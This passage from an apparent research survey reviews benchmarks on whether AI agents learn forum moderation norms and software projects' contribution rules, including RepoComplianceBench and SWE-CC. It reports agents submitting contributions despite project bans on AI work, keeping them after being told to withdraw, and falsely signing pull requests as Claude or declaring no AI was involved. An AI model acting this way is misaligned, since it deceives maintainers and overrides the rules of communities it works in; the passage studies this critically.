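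ChatGPT, which had no training on the removals, scored 0.59 without the subreddit's name, 0.72 with it and 0.63 when given the rules. The researchers suggest that the rules didn't help because ChatGPT already recognises the most common violations, such as abuse and spam, and because the written rules often don't show how moderators decide the rest. Both explanations are plausible, but the prompts differed in more than the rules. The prompt behind the 0.72 score named the subreddit and asked whether the comment would be deleted there, while the rules prompt, as printed in the paper, left out the name and asked whether the rules prohibited the comment.

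The study also gives separate results for five subreddits where trained classifiers did much better than ChatGPT, and the rules did help ChatGPT in all five. On r/fantasyfootball, the rules raised ChatGPT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.32 to 0.48, compared with 0.82 for the trained classifier. A model that removed everything would get 0.67 on a balanced sample, so even with the rules ChatGPT missed most of what these moderators removed.

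PAT's table also shows that communities can share a rule but enforce it differently. Many subreddits forbid off-topic posts, but on r/Games even place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" had unusually high removal scores, which Kim and colleagues interpret as a lower tolerance for off-topic discussion. Enforcement of civility rules also varies. Direct insults to someone's intelligence scored high almost everywhere, but one of the six subreddits the researchers compared was much more lenient about phrases that tell another person what to do. They think it may be an advice forum, where such phrases are normal. An agent that had read only "be civil" would not know which phrases each subreddit tolerates.

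However, a high score does not always correspond to a convention. Kim and colleagues noticed that the word "mod", short for moderator, had a high score in many subreddits, so they had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticising them. Of 60 classifiers, 16 would have removed all 50. The moderators may have objected only to complaints about moderation, but most of the comments that mentioned them were complaints, so the classifiers learned to react to the word.

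PAT infers criteria without a written rule by fitting a model to thousands of labelled comments from one forum. An agent that reads a moderation log must rely on the far fewer cases it can read during the task, but it can look at the surrounding discussion and consider what a moderator might have been trying to prevent. PAT's results show that the removals contain a good deal of information about local criteria, but not whether an agent can extract that information by reading.

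### Past decisions in the prompt

Mazzoni and Failla come closer to answering it because they give models written rules and past decisions, both separately and together. They tested Jev and Laya, two "System One Models", which read ordinary text but return a choice with a probability instead of writing an answer. For each comment in the PluRule benchmark, the researchers retrieved the five most similar past comments from the same subreddit, which they call precedents, and showed the model what had been decided about each. The table shows Jev's results, in percentages, when it could choose from all of the subreddit's rules.

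| Communities | Information in the prompt | Correct answers overall | Violations with the right rule named | Compliant comments passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six largest | Rules | 52.7 | 37.1 | 68.3 |
| Six largest | Rules and precedents | 65.1 | 62.3 | 67.8 |
| Full test set | Rules | 48.4 | 35.3 | 61.4 |
| Full test set | Rules and precedents | 53.6 | 43.9 | 63.2 |

In the six largest communities, the precedents helped Jev identify many more violations while still passing almost as many compliant comments, so it had become better at telling violations from compliant comments and was not just flagging more. The improvement was smaller across the full test set, possibly because many subreddits in it had fewer similar cases to retrieve. Laya hardly benefited, as its overall score fell by 1.4 points in the six communities and rose by 1.4 points on the full test set.

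Jev did even better with precedents and no written rules, scoring 72.5 per cent in the six communities and 58.3 per cent on the full test set. But in this condition it could choose only from the rules that the retrieved comments had broken, plus "no rules broken", so it had fewer wrong answers to choose from. On the full test set it passed 90 per cent of the compliant comments but named the right rule for only 27 per cent of the violations.

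These precedents also reveal part of the answer, because each one is labelled with the rule it broke. Mazzoni and Failla removed this help in a test on sentences classified under 41 parts of Facebook's hate-speech policy. They replaced the name of each part with an arbitrary code, so the model could only compare the new sentence with the old ones. Jev gave the correct answer 52.5 per cent of the time with codes and 50.9 per cent with names. The test with codes is close to the rule-withheld condition, and it shows that a model can apply a category it knows only from a few examples. But models have had a lot of training on hate speech, so a subreddit's private customs could be much harder.

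Two features of the PluRule test limit what can be concluded from it about learning a community's conventions. First, all of the precedents came from the same subreddit as the comment, so the test didn't measure how much another subreddit's precedents would have helped. Those might have helped too, because examples can improve a model's answers even when some of their labels are wrong, by showing it the format and the range of possible answers. Second, in the six-community test, the researchers excluded only the comment's own discussion from the precedents, so some precedents may be later than the comment. A chronological split would have prevented this.

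*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with general-purpose models, including Gemini 3.5 and GPT-5.6. It uses 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network whose own moderation service applies one policy to everyone. Some prompts contained the written policy, in varying detail. Others contained ten safe posts and, for each category of violation, ten posts that Bluesky had already labelled. On a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with the examples, while GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 and 0.42. Only about 27 of these posts were unsafe, so small differences between the two kinds of prompt mean very little.

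The choice of examples mattered more. The models did best with typical examples of each category. They did much worse with the examples most similar to the post under review, which led them to flag too many posts. This is surprising because Mazzoni and Failla also used the most similar cases, which raised Jev's AUC from 0.89 to 0.94 on a text version of the same Bluesky posts.

This is probably because they retrieved both safe and unsafe posts, whereas Majumdar and colleagues retrieved similar posts only from those that Bluesky had labelled as violations. If all the similar posts retrieved for a harmless post are violations, the harmless post will look like a violation too. An agent given only a forum's removals could make the same mistake, so a tester should also include similar contributions that the community accepted.

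The Bluesky study has a further problem as a test of learning from practice, because the researchers decided the correct answers themselves. Two of them labelled every post using Bluesky's categories, and a third settled their disagreements. They labelled as safe about 16 per cent of the posts that Bluesky had moderated, so a model that learned from the examples to decide exactly as Bluesky does would be marked wrong on those posts. The similar scores for policy and examples therefore do not show that the two are equally good guides to what Bluesky's moderators would do.

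*CHAIRO* (2026) retrieves past cases similar to a new post, has a language model infer a rule from them, and then uses the rule to judge the post. A tester could read the rule and see whether a mistake came from inferring it or from applying it. However, CHAIRO also trains its models on annotated cases, so its performance does not depend only on reading the retrieved cases.

In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained models to match a comment with the rule it breaks, using data from Reddit and Lemmy, a decentralised alternative. They report that the models also work on communities and rules that were not in the training data. That would be useful to a new forum with clear rules, but it wouldn't help with an unwritten convention, which has no text to match.

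### Judging posts and writing them

In all of these studies, a model reads one comment that somebody else wrote and answers a direct question about whether it breaks a rule. Taking part in a community is a different task, even if the conventions are the same, because the agent has to write its own posts and nobody asks it whether they break a rule. An agent writing for r/AskHistorians might recognise unsupported speculation in another person's answer and still speculate in its own, because it is focused on the historical question.

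An agent can also learn more from moderation about what to avoid than about what to contribute. If a forum removes 2 per cent of its comments, an agent could pass nearly every time by posting short, bland replies that contribute little. The same problem arose with compliance rates in software, where a one-line commit can earn a perfect score. A test of participation needs to measure whether the community welcomes a post as well as whether it tolerates it.

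Votes are one such measure. *VASTU* (2026) tests whether models can recognise what a subreddit approves of, by comparing comments in the top 5 per cent of its scores (upvotes minus downvotes) with comments below the 70th percentile. It concludes that language models struggle with this. *The Language of Approval* (2025), which examined posts from 100 subreddits, found a persistent gap between the communities' guidelines and what their members reward. An agent could therefore follow every written rule and still get a poor reception. But anyone who reads a post can vote on it, so votes are weaker evidence of insider judgement than a moderator's decision.

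An agent is also likely to make different mistakes from the people in the removal records. It will seldom insult anyone, but it may invent a source, describe a personal experience it never had, or write five paragraphs where regulars would write one line. Moderators in 2016 had few comments by language models to remove, so a model could match all of their decisions about insults and memes and still predict poorly how they would judge an agent's posts.

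Two recent studies do have models write. In *Handle with CARE* (2026), a model reads a news article and writes one comment on it. One version of the prompt does not mention a community, another names the subreddit, and a third adds the subreddit's description of itself and asks the model to reason about the community's values first. The researchers compare the model's comment with real comments from that subreddit. This measures how closely a model can imitate a community, which is not quite the same as whether the community would accept its comment, since moderators may dislike a typical comment and an unusual one may be very welcome. The prompts contain no past discussions, so any knowledge of the community beyond its name and description has to come from the model's training.

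*Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) is closer to a test of acceptable participation. It uses a second language model to check AI-written replies to posts in online health communities against norms such as citing sources, respecting anonymity and using the community's coded language. The checker's reliability depends on the norm, with F1 scores of 0.95 for whether a reply instils hope, 0.74 for whether it avoids prescriptive guidance and 0.70 for whether it cites sources. Mistakes about the last two could cause harm in a health forum.

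A classifier trained on a forum's past removals has the advantage of reflecting what the forum's moderators did, but it was trained on comments written by people and may reject an agent's post for a superficial reason. For example, the 16 classifiers that removed every neutral comment about moderators would probably also reject a reply in which an agent thanked the moderators.

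## Finding and following written contribution guides

A forum usually lists its rules on one page, so researchers can copy them into a model's prompt. Software projects spread theirs across a contribution guide, the template that fills in the description of each new pull request, and a documentation website. Many projects also have a file called AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's coding tool, with instructions for AI agents. Harnesses commonly load this file into the model's context when a session starts, but the agent has to find and open the contribution guide to learn the rules in it.

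llama.cpp, a program for running language models on one's own computer, has rules in both kinds of place. As Yang and colleagues describe, an agent that starts work in its repository learns from AGENTS.md which AI contributions the project refuses and which steps it reserves for people. The rules on disclosing AI help and checking the work are in the contribution guide and the pull-request template, and an agent may never think to look there.

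### Rules about AI contributions

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark around such rules, called RepoComplianceBench. They read the AI policies of 102 open-source communities, split them into 455 rules and tested four types:

- Refuse: the project does not accept AI-generated contributions, so the agent should decline to make one.
- Disclose: the contributor must say that AI helped.
- Verify: the contributor must run certain checks before submitting.
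- Hand off: a person must carry out a particular step, such as opening the pull request.

Each task is a real, fairly simple issue from a repository whose policy contains one of these rules. The final set has 106 issues from 49 repositories. The agent has to fix the issue, commit the fix and write a pull-request description, which together stand in for submitting a pull request. A program scores what it can from the agent's trajectory, such as whether a required check ran. A language model judges the rest using a human-written rubric and must cite evidence for each answer. Partial or uncertain compliance counts as a failure.

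The study compares four conditions. In the unaided condition, the agent gets the repository as it is. The reminder condition adds one sentence to AGENTS.md saying that a policy exists, and the quotation condition adds the exact rule. In the feedback condition, an agent that broke the rule unaided gets one message in the same session that names the clause and asks it to fix its submission. This condition tests whether the agent can fix a mistake rather than whether it can find a rule.

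Agents almost never looked for the rules, opening the relevant policy file in only 12 (3.5 per cent) of 347 unaided runs where the harness had not already loaded the rule. Only six of the 248 unaided violations came after an agent had opened the file, so there is very little evidence here about what agents do with a rule they have found for themselves.

The table shows how many runs complied under each condition. The feedback rows count only the runs that received a message. Totals differ slightly between cells because the researchers dropped runs that crashed or retrieved the real fix.

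| Rule | Condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Unaided | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Disclose | Reminder | 4 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 18 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Disclose | Quotation | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Disclose | Repaired after feedback | 17 of 23 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Verify | Unaided | 14 of 26 | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
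| Verify | Reminder | 12 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 12 of 26 |
| Verify | Quotation | 12 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| Verify | Repaired after feedback | 13 of 14 | 27 of 27 | 2 of 2 | 16 of 19 |
| Refuse | Unaided | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refuse | Reminder | 0 of 28 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refuse | Quotation | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refuse | Repaired after feedback | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

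Yang and colleagues write that a reminder, a quotation of the rule or one round of feedback raises compliance to between 77 and 100 per cent, which is more than these counts support for disclosure and verification. The reminder never brought disclosure above 60 per cent, and it did nothing for DeepSeek or Sonnet. Quoting the rule raised it to about 77 per cent for two of the four agents. Neither made a clear difference to verification. Only feedback comes close to the claim, but GPT-5.3-Codex still reached just 55 per cent on disclosure, including the runs that had complied unaided.

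Judging by the gap between the quotation and unaided conditions, failing to find the disclosure rule lowered compliance by about 40 percentage points for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, but did not lower it for DeepSeek. For verification, the gap is close to zero for all four models. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve, since it ran the required checks in 23 of 25 unaided runs, presumably because it runs such checks by default.

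GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in only 2 of 26 runs with the rule in its context, but in all 27 runs where a message told it that it had broken the rule, so it was clearly able to run them. It may have treated a sentence in AGENTS.md as background and the message as a request. A tester who saw only the unaided score might conclude that the agent needed a better way of finding rules, but that probably would not have helped.

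Agents can also make false disclosures. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their pull requests as Claude, which the judge marked as a violation. Some agents ticked a box in the template declaring that no AI was involved. The study attributes GPT-5.3-Codex's low repair rate mainly to wrong names. These agents understood that the project wanted a disclosure, so their failures are weak evidence about whether they can learn a convention. A harness that inserted the model's real name would prevent the error.

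### When a ban conflicts with the user's request

The refusal results are the most striking in the study, but they are harder to interpret. When an unaided agent has not opened the policy, it fails to refuse mostly because it does not know about the ban. Quoting the ban in the agent's context makes ignorance a much weaker explanation. The agent then has a user who wants an issue fixed and a community that bans AI contributions, and it could fully understand the ban and still do what the user asked.

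Other evidence suggests that models often give the user priority. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 32 tasks in which two sources of instructions contradict each other. When the user's request contradicted the project's documentation, the eight models tested followed the user in 67 to 96 per cent of cases. Each percentage is based on only a few tasks. Some conflicts concern matters such as the language of a reply or the use of emoji, where deferring to the user is more reasonable than it is for a ban.

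An agent has good reason to refuse, because a user has no authority to waive a project's ban and maintainers usually adopt one to avoid reviewing this kind of work. But the user may want the fix for a private copy of the program, which creates no work for the maintainers. An agent could reasonably write the fix and warn the user not to submit it. That agent would probably fail in RepoComplianceBench, because a commit with a completed description counts as a submission, and the agent complies only if it declines and gives the ban as its reason.

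This strict definition does keep failed runs from being counted as refusals. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution. The researchers read those trajectories and found that the agent had failed to solve the issue or had given up, and that it never mentioned the policy.

In the feedback condition, the latest instruction the agent receives supports the community's position. Even so, GPT-5.5 kept its contribution in all 30 runs, and Sonnet, the most responsive, withdrew its contribution in 7 out of 30. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents accept instructions that extend their work but resist those that undo it. However, they describe the message in one place as a request to fix the submission and in another as a request to withdraw it. An agent told to fix a submission could easily take this to mean that it should keep it, so whether these runs count as defiance depends heavily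 on the exact wording.

They also suggest that more capable models resist more, partly because GPT-5.5 withdrew in 0 of 30 runs and GPT-5.3-Codex in 2 of 30. If the two models were equally likely to withdraw, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. GPT-5.5 was also the only agent to refuse when the rule was quoted, which contradicts the suggestion about capability and the abstract's statement that no agent refuses under any condition.

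A tester could distinguish agents that don't know about the ban from agents that know about it but put the user's request first. In one run, the tester could ask the agent directly whether the project accepts AI contributions, which would show whether it can find and understand the ban. In another, the user could ask for a pull request only if the project's rules allow one, which removes the conflict between the request and the ban. If refusals then became common, the low refusal rates in the original design would mostly reflect deference to the user. The tester should also record fixes that come with a warning as a separate outcome.

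The hand-off rules raise the same problem, since the user asked for a finished contribution and the rule requires the agent to stop partway. No agent handed over the protected step in any of the 37 unaided runs, and only DeepSeek responded to feedback, in 3 of 9 runs. These figures are very uncertain because each agent had only nine or ten runs. A result of 0 out of 9 is compatible with a true rate as high as 34 per cent. The study gives no usable estimates for reminders or quotations here.

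### Turning documentation into automatic checks

AI policies are a small part of what projects write for contributors. SWE-CC, the benchmark by Dang and colleagues, covers contributor documentation much more broadly, including guidance on commit messages, tests, docstrings (descriptions attached to functions in the code) and release notes. Claude Opus 5 read the 12 projects' documentation, pull-request templates and files for AI agents, and broke all of this into 1,759 separate obligations.

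The researchers then narrowed these down. They dropped 770 obligations that they could not or did not want to score, for one of four reasons:

- The run would leave no evidence, as with rules about responding to a reviewer.
- The documentation did not define what counts as passing.
- Another rule already covered the same thing.
- The rule depended on an outside fact, such as whether this was the contributor's first pull request.

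Of the remaining 989 recommendations, they set aside 166 and turned the other 823 into small programs called checkers. Scoring with checkers takes little effort and is repeatable, but it leaves out standards that a human reviewer could easily apply and a program cannot.

Each checker has a precondition, which selects the items a rule applies to, and a postcondition, which tests each of them. For example, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, asks contributors to keep the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. For this rule, the precondition selects every commit the agent made, and the postcondition checks that each first line is within the limit. If the agent made no commit, the rule does not apply. Checkers grade only what the agent wrote or changed, so an agent isn't penalized for a badly formatted docstring it never touched.

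The tasks are the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, extended so that the agent must also update tests and documentation where needed, make a commit and write a pull-request description. Many rules never applied, because these issues are bug fixes. SymPy has 27 rules on special kinds of change, mostly about retiring old features, and only two ever applied. Across the benchmark, 304 of the 823 rules did not apply in any run.

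In Dang and colleagues' Native setting, the agent gets only the documentation's address. In their Consolidated setting, it gets a local file of the extracted rules. Both prompts include a bold instruction to read the rules before starting. Native therefore leaves the agent to find the rules with a strong hint, while Consolidated comes close to supplying them. The local file also rewrites the documentation as short statements with one obligation each, in almost the form that the checkers test, so any improvement may come partly from clearer wording and not only from easier access.

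### What agents read and how well they complied

The next table shows results for four models in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The reading figures are percentages of the 500 runs, and the compliance figures are percentages of the applicable rules that a checker could grade.

| Model and harness | Tried to fetch the guide | Received some of its text | Compliance with address only | Opened the local file | Compliance with local file |
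|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, mini-SWE-agent | 50.0 | 13.2 | 51.8 | 100.0 | 67.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 75.6 | 43.2 | 55.3 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 10.0 | 0.4 | 53.9 | 100.0 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenHands | 2.8 | 1.0 | 56.3 | 98.6 | 66.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 34.8 | 10.6 | 61.3 | 100.0 | 67.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenHands | 51.0 | 31.6 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 71.2 |
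| Kimi K2.5, mini-SWE-agent | 3.6 | 0.2 | 55.9 | 42.6 | 56.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, OpenHands | 3.6 | 0.6 | 57.2 | 91.4 | 62.4 |

Unlike the agents in RepoComplianceBench, which did not know there was a policy to read, these agents were explicitly told to read one. Gemini and Kimi still tried in at most a tenth of their runs. This is a failure to follow the user's instructions, and it reveals little about whether an agent would look for a guide without being told to.

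More than half of the attempts agents did make retrieved no policy text. The researchers attribute this partly to limits on how much output the harness passes to the model, and partly to agents mishandling the response. mini-SWE-agent cuts long outputs to 10,000 characters, and the researchers exempted the local rules file, but not web pages, from this limit. The address-only setting therefore also tests how well each harness handles web pages. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 57 per cent of attempts in OpenHands retrieved some text, compared with 26 per cent in mini-SWE-agent.

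The local file raised compliance by 8.7 percentage points on average and had almost no effect on functional success. The smallest gain was one point, for Kimi in mini-SWE-agent. Kimi opened the file in only 43 per cent of those runs, so the small gain may not mean that it ignores rules it has read. Even if the whole gain came from the runs in which it opened the file, though, compliance in those runs rose by only about 2.3 points. In OpenHands, Kimi opened the file much more often and gained 5.2 points.

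The average also hides large differences between kinds of rule. These are the compliance percentages for OpenHands, averaged over the four models.

| Category | Number of rules | Address only | Local file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git and commit conventions | 40 | 63.4 | 90.1 |
| Pull-request and release information | 57 | 39.6 | 58.9 |
| Code and quality | 35 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| AI-assisted contributions | 37 | 20.6 | 30.7 |
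| Tests and test style | 160 | 71.0 | 74.6 |
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.2 | 85.9 |
| Specialised changes | 107 | 72.8 | 69.3 |
| Documentation and docstrings | 224 | 62.2 | 62.6 |

The file helped most with commit messages, where compliance rose by 27 points. Commit rules are often arbitrary, like Django's preference for the past tense, and easy to follow once the agent knows them, so agents had evidently lacked the information. Compliance with documentation rules barely changed, which suggests that not knowing them was seldom the main obstacle.

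Rules on AI-assisted contributions have by far the lowest compliance, and Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that agents often omit required disclosures. That is probably true, but the benchmark also limits how well agents can score in this category. Eighteen of its checkers, most of them for these rules, concern something only a person can do, such as certifying that a human has read and understood the change, so reading the rules more carefully would not help an autonomous agent with them. The researchers wrote test cases for these checkers in which an agent breaks the rule or the rule does not apply, but none in which an agent passes.

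OpenHands also has an advantage in this category because its standard prompt includes an instruction to disclose AI involvement in pull-request descriptions and other messages that people will read. In the address-only setting, compliance with AI rules was 20.6 per cent in OpenHands and 15.3 per cent in mini-SWE-agent. The prompt may account for some of the difference.

These rules have a large effect on the overall result. They make up 4 per cent of the 823 rules, but they apply in nearly every run and so produce about a fifth of all verdicts. The category scores and verdict counts imply that, without these rules, average compliance in the address-only setting would rise from about 56 to 66 per cent in mini-SWE-agent and from about 58 to 68 per cent in OpenHands.

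By the same calculation, AI rules account for nearly 40 per cent of all violations. This affects another of the study's main claims, that about half of the violations in successful runs happened while the agent was working, so inspecting the final patch would miss them. The labelling guide treats rules about disclosing how the work was produced as rules about the trajectory. A disclosure missing from the finished pull request may therefore count as a violation during the work, although a maintainer could see that it was missing by reading the description.

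### Two violation rates for the same runs

Dang and colleagues report in one place that agents violate 43.1 per cent of applicable rules and in another that they violate 34.1 per cent. The two figures have different denominators. The 43.1 per cent is 100 minus the average address-only compliance rate of 56.9 per cent, and it excludes rules that applied but that no checker could grade.

The 34.1 per cent comes only from runs that fixed the issue. In these, agents broke an average of 7.7 of the 22.6 rules that applied. The denominator appears to include ungraded rules, which then count as unbroken. The study's counts across all address-only runs support this reading, since about 22 rules applied per run and the checkers graded about 18 of them. Dividing 7.7 by 18 gives 43 per cent.

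For the share of rules that agents broke, 43.1 per cent is the better figure among rules the checkers could grade. Among all the rules that applied, 34.1 per cent is close to a minimum, and the share would be about 52 per cent if agents had also broken every ungraded rule.

### How far the checkers can be trusted

Two software engineers independently reviewed 150 of the 823 checkers, comparing each program with the sentence it came from. They gave the same verdict on 94 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.72. Kappa is well below the raw agreement because both reviewers accepted most checkers and so would often have agreed by chance.

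Agreement between the reviewers shows that they applied a similar standard, but the checkers could still be wrong. The relevant measure of correctness is the acceptance rate, which was 87.2 per cent after weighting for project size. This implies that a reviewer would reject roughly 105 of the 823 checkers. The most common dispute was over preconditions broader than the rule, which can penalise an agent for unrelated work. The researchers did not correct or remove any checker after the review, so the rejected ones still contribute to the published scores. The reviewers did not maintain these projects, and they judged only whether a checker matched the written rule, not whether insiders enforce it.

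Most of the checkers (529 of 823, or 64 per cent) only approximate their rule. The checker for Django's past-tense rule tests for a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears on a list of 118 irregular forms. It matched a human reading on 3,647 of 3,661 commits. Other checkers are looser. When a contributor to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, marks a function as deprecated, the function should appear in a particular reference list. The checker accepts any edit to that list without confirming that the right name was added.

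The main result does not seem to depend on the approximate checkers. When the researchers counted only the 294 exact checkers, no compliance rate changed by more than 4.7 points, and the average benefit of the local file rose from 8.7 to 12.7 points. The ranking of models was less stable. The comparison does not show how many of the approximate checkers' verdicts were wrong, because an exact checker can also be wrong about its rule and these 294 cover a different mix of rules.

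A more serious concern is that the documentation and the code in the tasks are several years apart. The appendix describes how the researchers pinned each guide to a specific version, but the procedure includes no step for checking that a rule existed at the time of a task's code.

One rule for astropy, an astronomy library, requires a small changelog file in `docs/changes/`. If the task's code predates that rule, the agent will find an older changelog in a different format, and following that example will break the rule. It is fair to count this as a failure in the local-file setting, where the agent has the current rule, but much less fair in the address-only setting, where most runs received none of the documentation. Those runs mostly test whether the agents' habits, and whatever they copied from the old code, match standards that the projects may have adopted later.

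For checks that use a formatter or similar tool, the researchers run the tool before and after the agent's change and score the difference, so agents are not penalized for old code that already broke the rules. New code written in the old style can still fail. The researchers do not report how many rules are newer than the tasks, but many of those must be AI rules. Removing the AI rules alone would lower the violation rate from about 43 to about 33 per cent.

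The overall compliance rate depends heavily on how agents handle Django's conventions, because Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks. It supplies only 78 of the rules, while matplotlib, a plotting library, supplies 167 rules and 34 tasks.

### Guides that the harness loads

Several studies use the same kinds of file but make sure the agent receives them. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether such files help agents solve programming tasks. They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories whose developers had written an AGENTS.md or similar file, and ran four agents with the developers' file, with one written by a language model, and with none. The harness put the file into the agent's context, so the agents did not have to find it.

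The developers' files raised functional success by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which was not a statistically significant change (p = 0.21). The model-written files lowered it by about 2 points, also not significant, and raised costs by more than 20 per cent. These results are sometimes relevant to a project deciding whether to write such a file, but they do not measure whether the file helps agents follow conventions, such as adding a changelog entry.

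In the trajectories, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of this gap may exist because projects that mention uv are probably set up to use it. But agents also used project-specific tools more and ran more tests when the file was present than when the researchers had removed it. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally follow the files' instructions and that the files are useful for non-standard practices.

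This is hard to reconcile with RepoComplianceBench, where quoting a verification rule in AGENTS.md had no clear effect. The studies used different models, and one counted how often agents used a tool while the other recorded whether they ran any of the required checks. The wording of the instruction may also matter. If a file gives the exact test command, the agent can use it during the task, whereas a rule that contributors must verify their work adds an obligation at the end. Neither study compared the two kinds of wording directly.

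Ding and colleagues measure obedience more directly. Their main benchmark has 217 programming tasks, with an average of about 33 yes-or-no checks each. The checks cover instructions from the user, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the project's instruction files. Depending on the model, agents passed an average of 80 to 86 per cent of the checks per task, but they passed every check on only 10 to 28 per cent of tasks.

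If the best model had passed each check independently with a probability of 0.856, it would have passed all 33 on about 0.6 per cent of tasks. It actually passed all 33 on 28 per cent, so its failures were concentrated in some tasks.

The stricter score is also sensitive to marking errors, because a single wrong failure among 33 verdicts makes a perfect run count as unsuccessful. Language models judged the checks and agreed with human experts on 81.5 per cent of a sample with equal numbers of passes and failures, while the two experts agreed with each other on 91 per cent. The true share of perfect runs could therefore be noticeably higher or lower.

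The gap between these 80 to 86 per cent pass rates and the 57 to 71 per cent in SWE-CC's local-file setting is not good evidence of the effect of automatic loading. Many of OctoBench's checks cover things that capable models do routinely, such as calling a tool with valid arguments. It also uses tasks designed so that their instructions would come into play, whereas SWE-CC took its rules and tasks from separate sources.

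*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) removes AGENTS.md from the repository and provides guidance separately, either by giving the agent the whole file at the start or by giving it a hint about pages it can look up. This resembles the difference between supplying a rule and leaving the agent to find it. In all but one of the repositories, however, the pages are a broader, automatically generated wiki rather than the text of AGENTS.md, so any difference between the two methods could come from the content as well as the delivery.

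A cleaner comparison would keep the developers' text the same and change only where the agent encounters it: in its context, in a file the prompt mentions, or in a file it has to discover. The tasks that Gloaguen and colleagues collected would suit this well, since each includes the file that was in the repository just before the real fix. The tester would need to add checks for each file's conventions, because the existing tests measure only whether the code works.

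## Requirements taken from code review threads

Reviewers often ask for things that no contribution guide mentions. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) describes an agent that changed the documentation of a project called Phoenix. The reviewer pointed out that a different function, already present in a file the agent had not touched, was more commonly used for the job. Farrag wrote a program to search 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, and found that 6.5 per cent named existing code outside the proposed change. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many references. A reviewer who names existing code may only be mentioning a useful function, not expressing a convention, but the comment still passes on knowledge of the project that the patch lacked.

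Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), in *Mining software repositories for social norms*, argued that the norms of open-source communities are mostly implicit and hidden in records such as code review threads, and proposed extracting them. Two benchmarks from 2026, SWE-Shield and SWE-Gate, turn reviewers' requests into tests for coding agents. SWE-Shield tests each requirement in the project it came from and uses language models to judge compliance, while SWE-Gate moves requirements to other projects and checks them by running code.

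### Why an objection is evidence

A reviewer's objection shows that somebody minded when a contributor departed from a practice, which a pattern in existing code cannot show. It can also reveal that a convention requires something the patch lacks. If a patch is rejected because it has no changelog entry, an observer cannot learn the reason from the patch unless the reviewer states it.

A single objection may still express only the reviewer's taste. Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, built this uncertainty into a simulation in which an agent learns norms by watching others. The agent sees what the others do and when somebody reacts with disapproval, and it allows for a small chance that the reaction reflects a personal norm. It then updates the odds that a shared norm exists:

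odds after = odds before × P(observations if the norm exists) / P(observations if there is no norm).

The same reasoning works for reviews. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers object to half of all violations of a real convention, and that they would object to the same thing 5 per cent of the time out of taste if there were no convention. An objection then multiplies the odds that the convention exists by 0.5/0.05 = 10, while a violation that passes without comment multiplies them by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. If the odds start at 1 to 20, one objection raises them to 1 to 2, and a second, from another reviewer on another pull request, raises them to 5 to 1. A second objection from the same reviewer would add much less, because it could come from the same taste.

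Cranefield and colleagues note that objections are rare where nearly everyone complies. A benchmark built from objections will therefore contain mostly conventions that contributors often break. It will contain few that regulars follow without thinking, so an agent might break those undetected.

### Turning a comment into a test item

Suppose that a contributor proposes a new Jinja filter that picks the longest item from a list, and a reviewer leaves four comments:

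- "Please rebase this."
- "It crashes if the list contains a number."
- "I'd call this variable `item`."
- "Return undefined for an empty list, like `first` and `max`."

The request to rebase (move the change onto the latest version of the code) is about procedure, not the patch. The comment about the crash restates the functional requirement, so a test based on it would only measure functional success again. The request about the variable name may be one person's preference. Only the comment about empty lists is useful, because a filter could do its main job without meeting that requirement, and the requirement would also apply to the next filter.

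A tester also has to state when that comment's requirement applies, because the comment was attached to a particular line of code. In this case, the requirement applies to filters that pick out one element. A condition covering every filter that reduces a list to a single value would wrongly penalise `sum`, which returns zero for an empty list. A condition naming only the new filter would be useless for any other task.

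Many review comments contain no request. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) removes comments that consist only of emoji, links or acknowledgements such as "LGTM" (looks good to me) before it classifies the review comments on agents' pull requests. Instead of converting comments into requirements, a tester could give the agent a faulty patch along with the review, as in *OmniCode* (2026), but that tests whether an agent can act on an objection it has already received.

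### How SWE-Shield extracts its constraints

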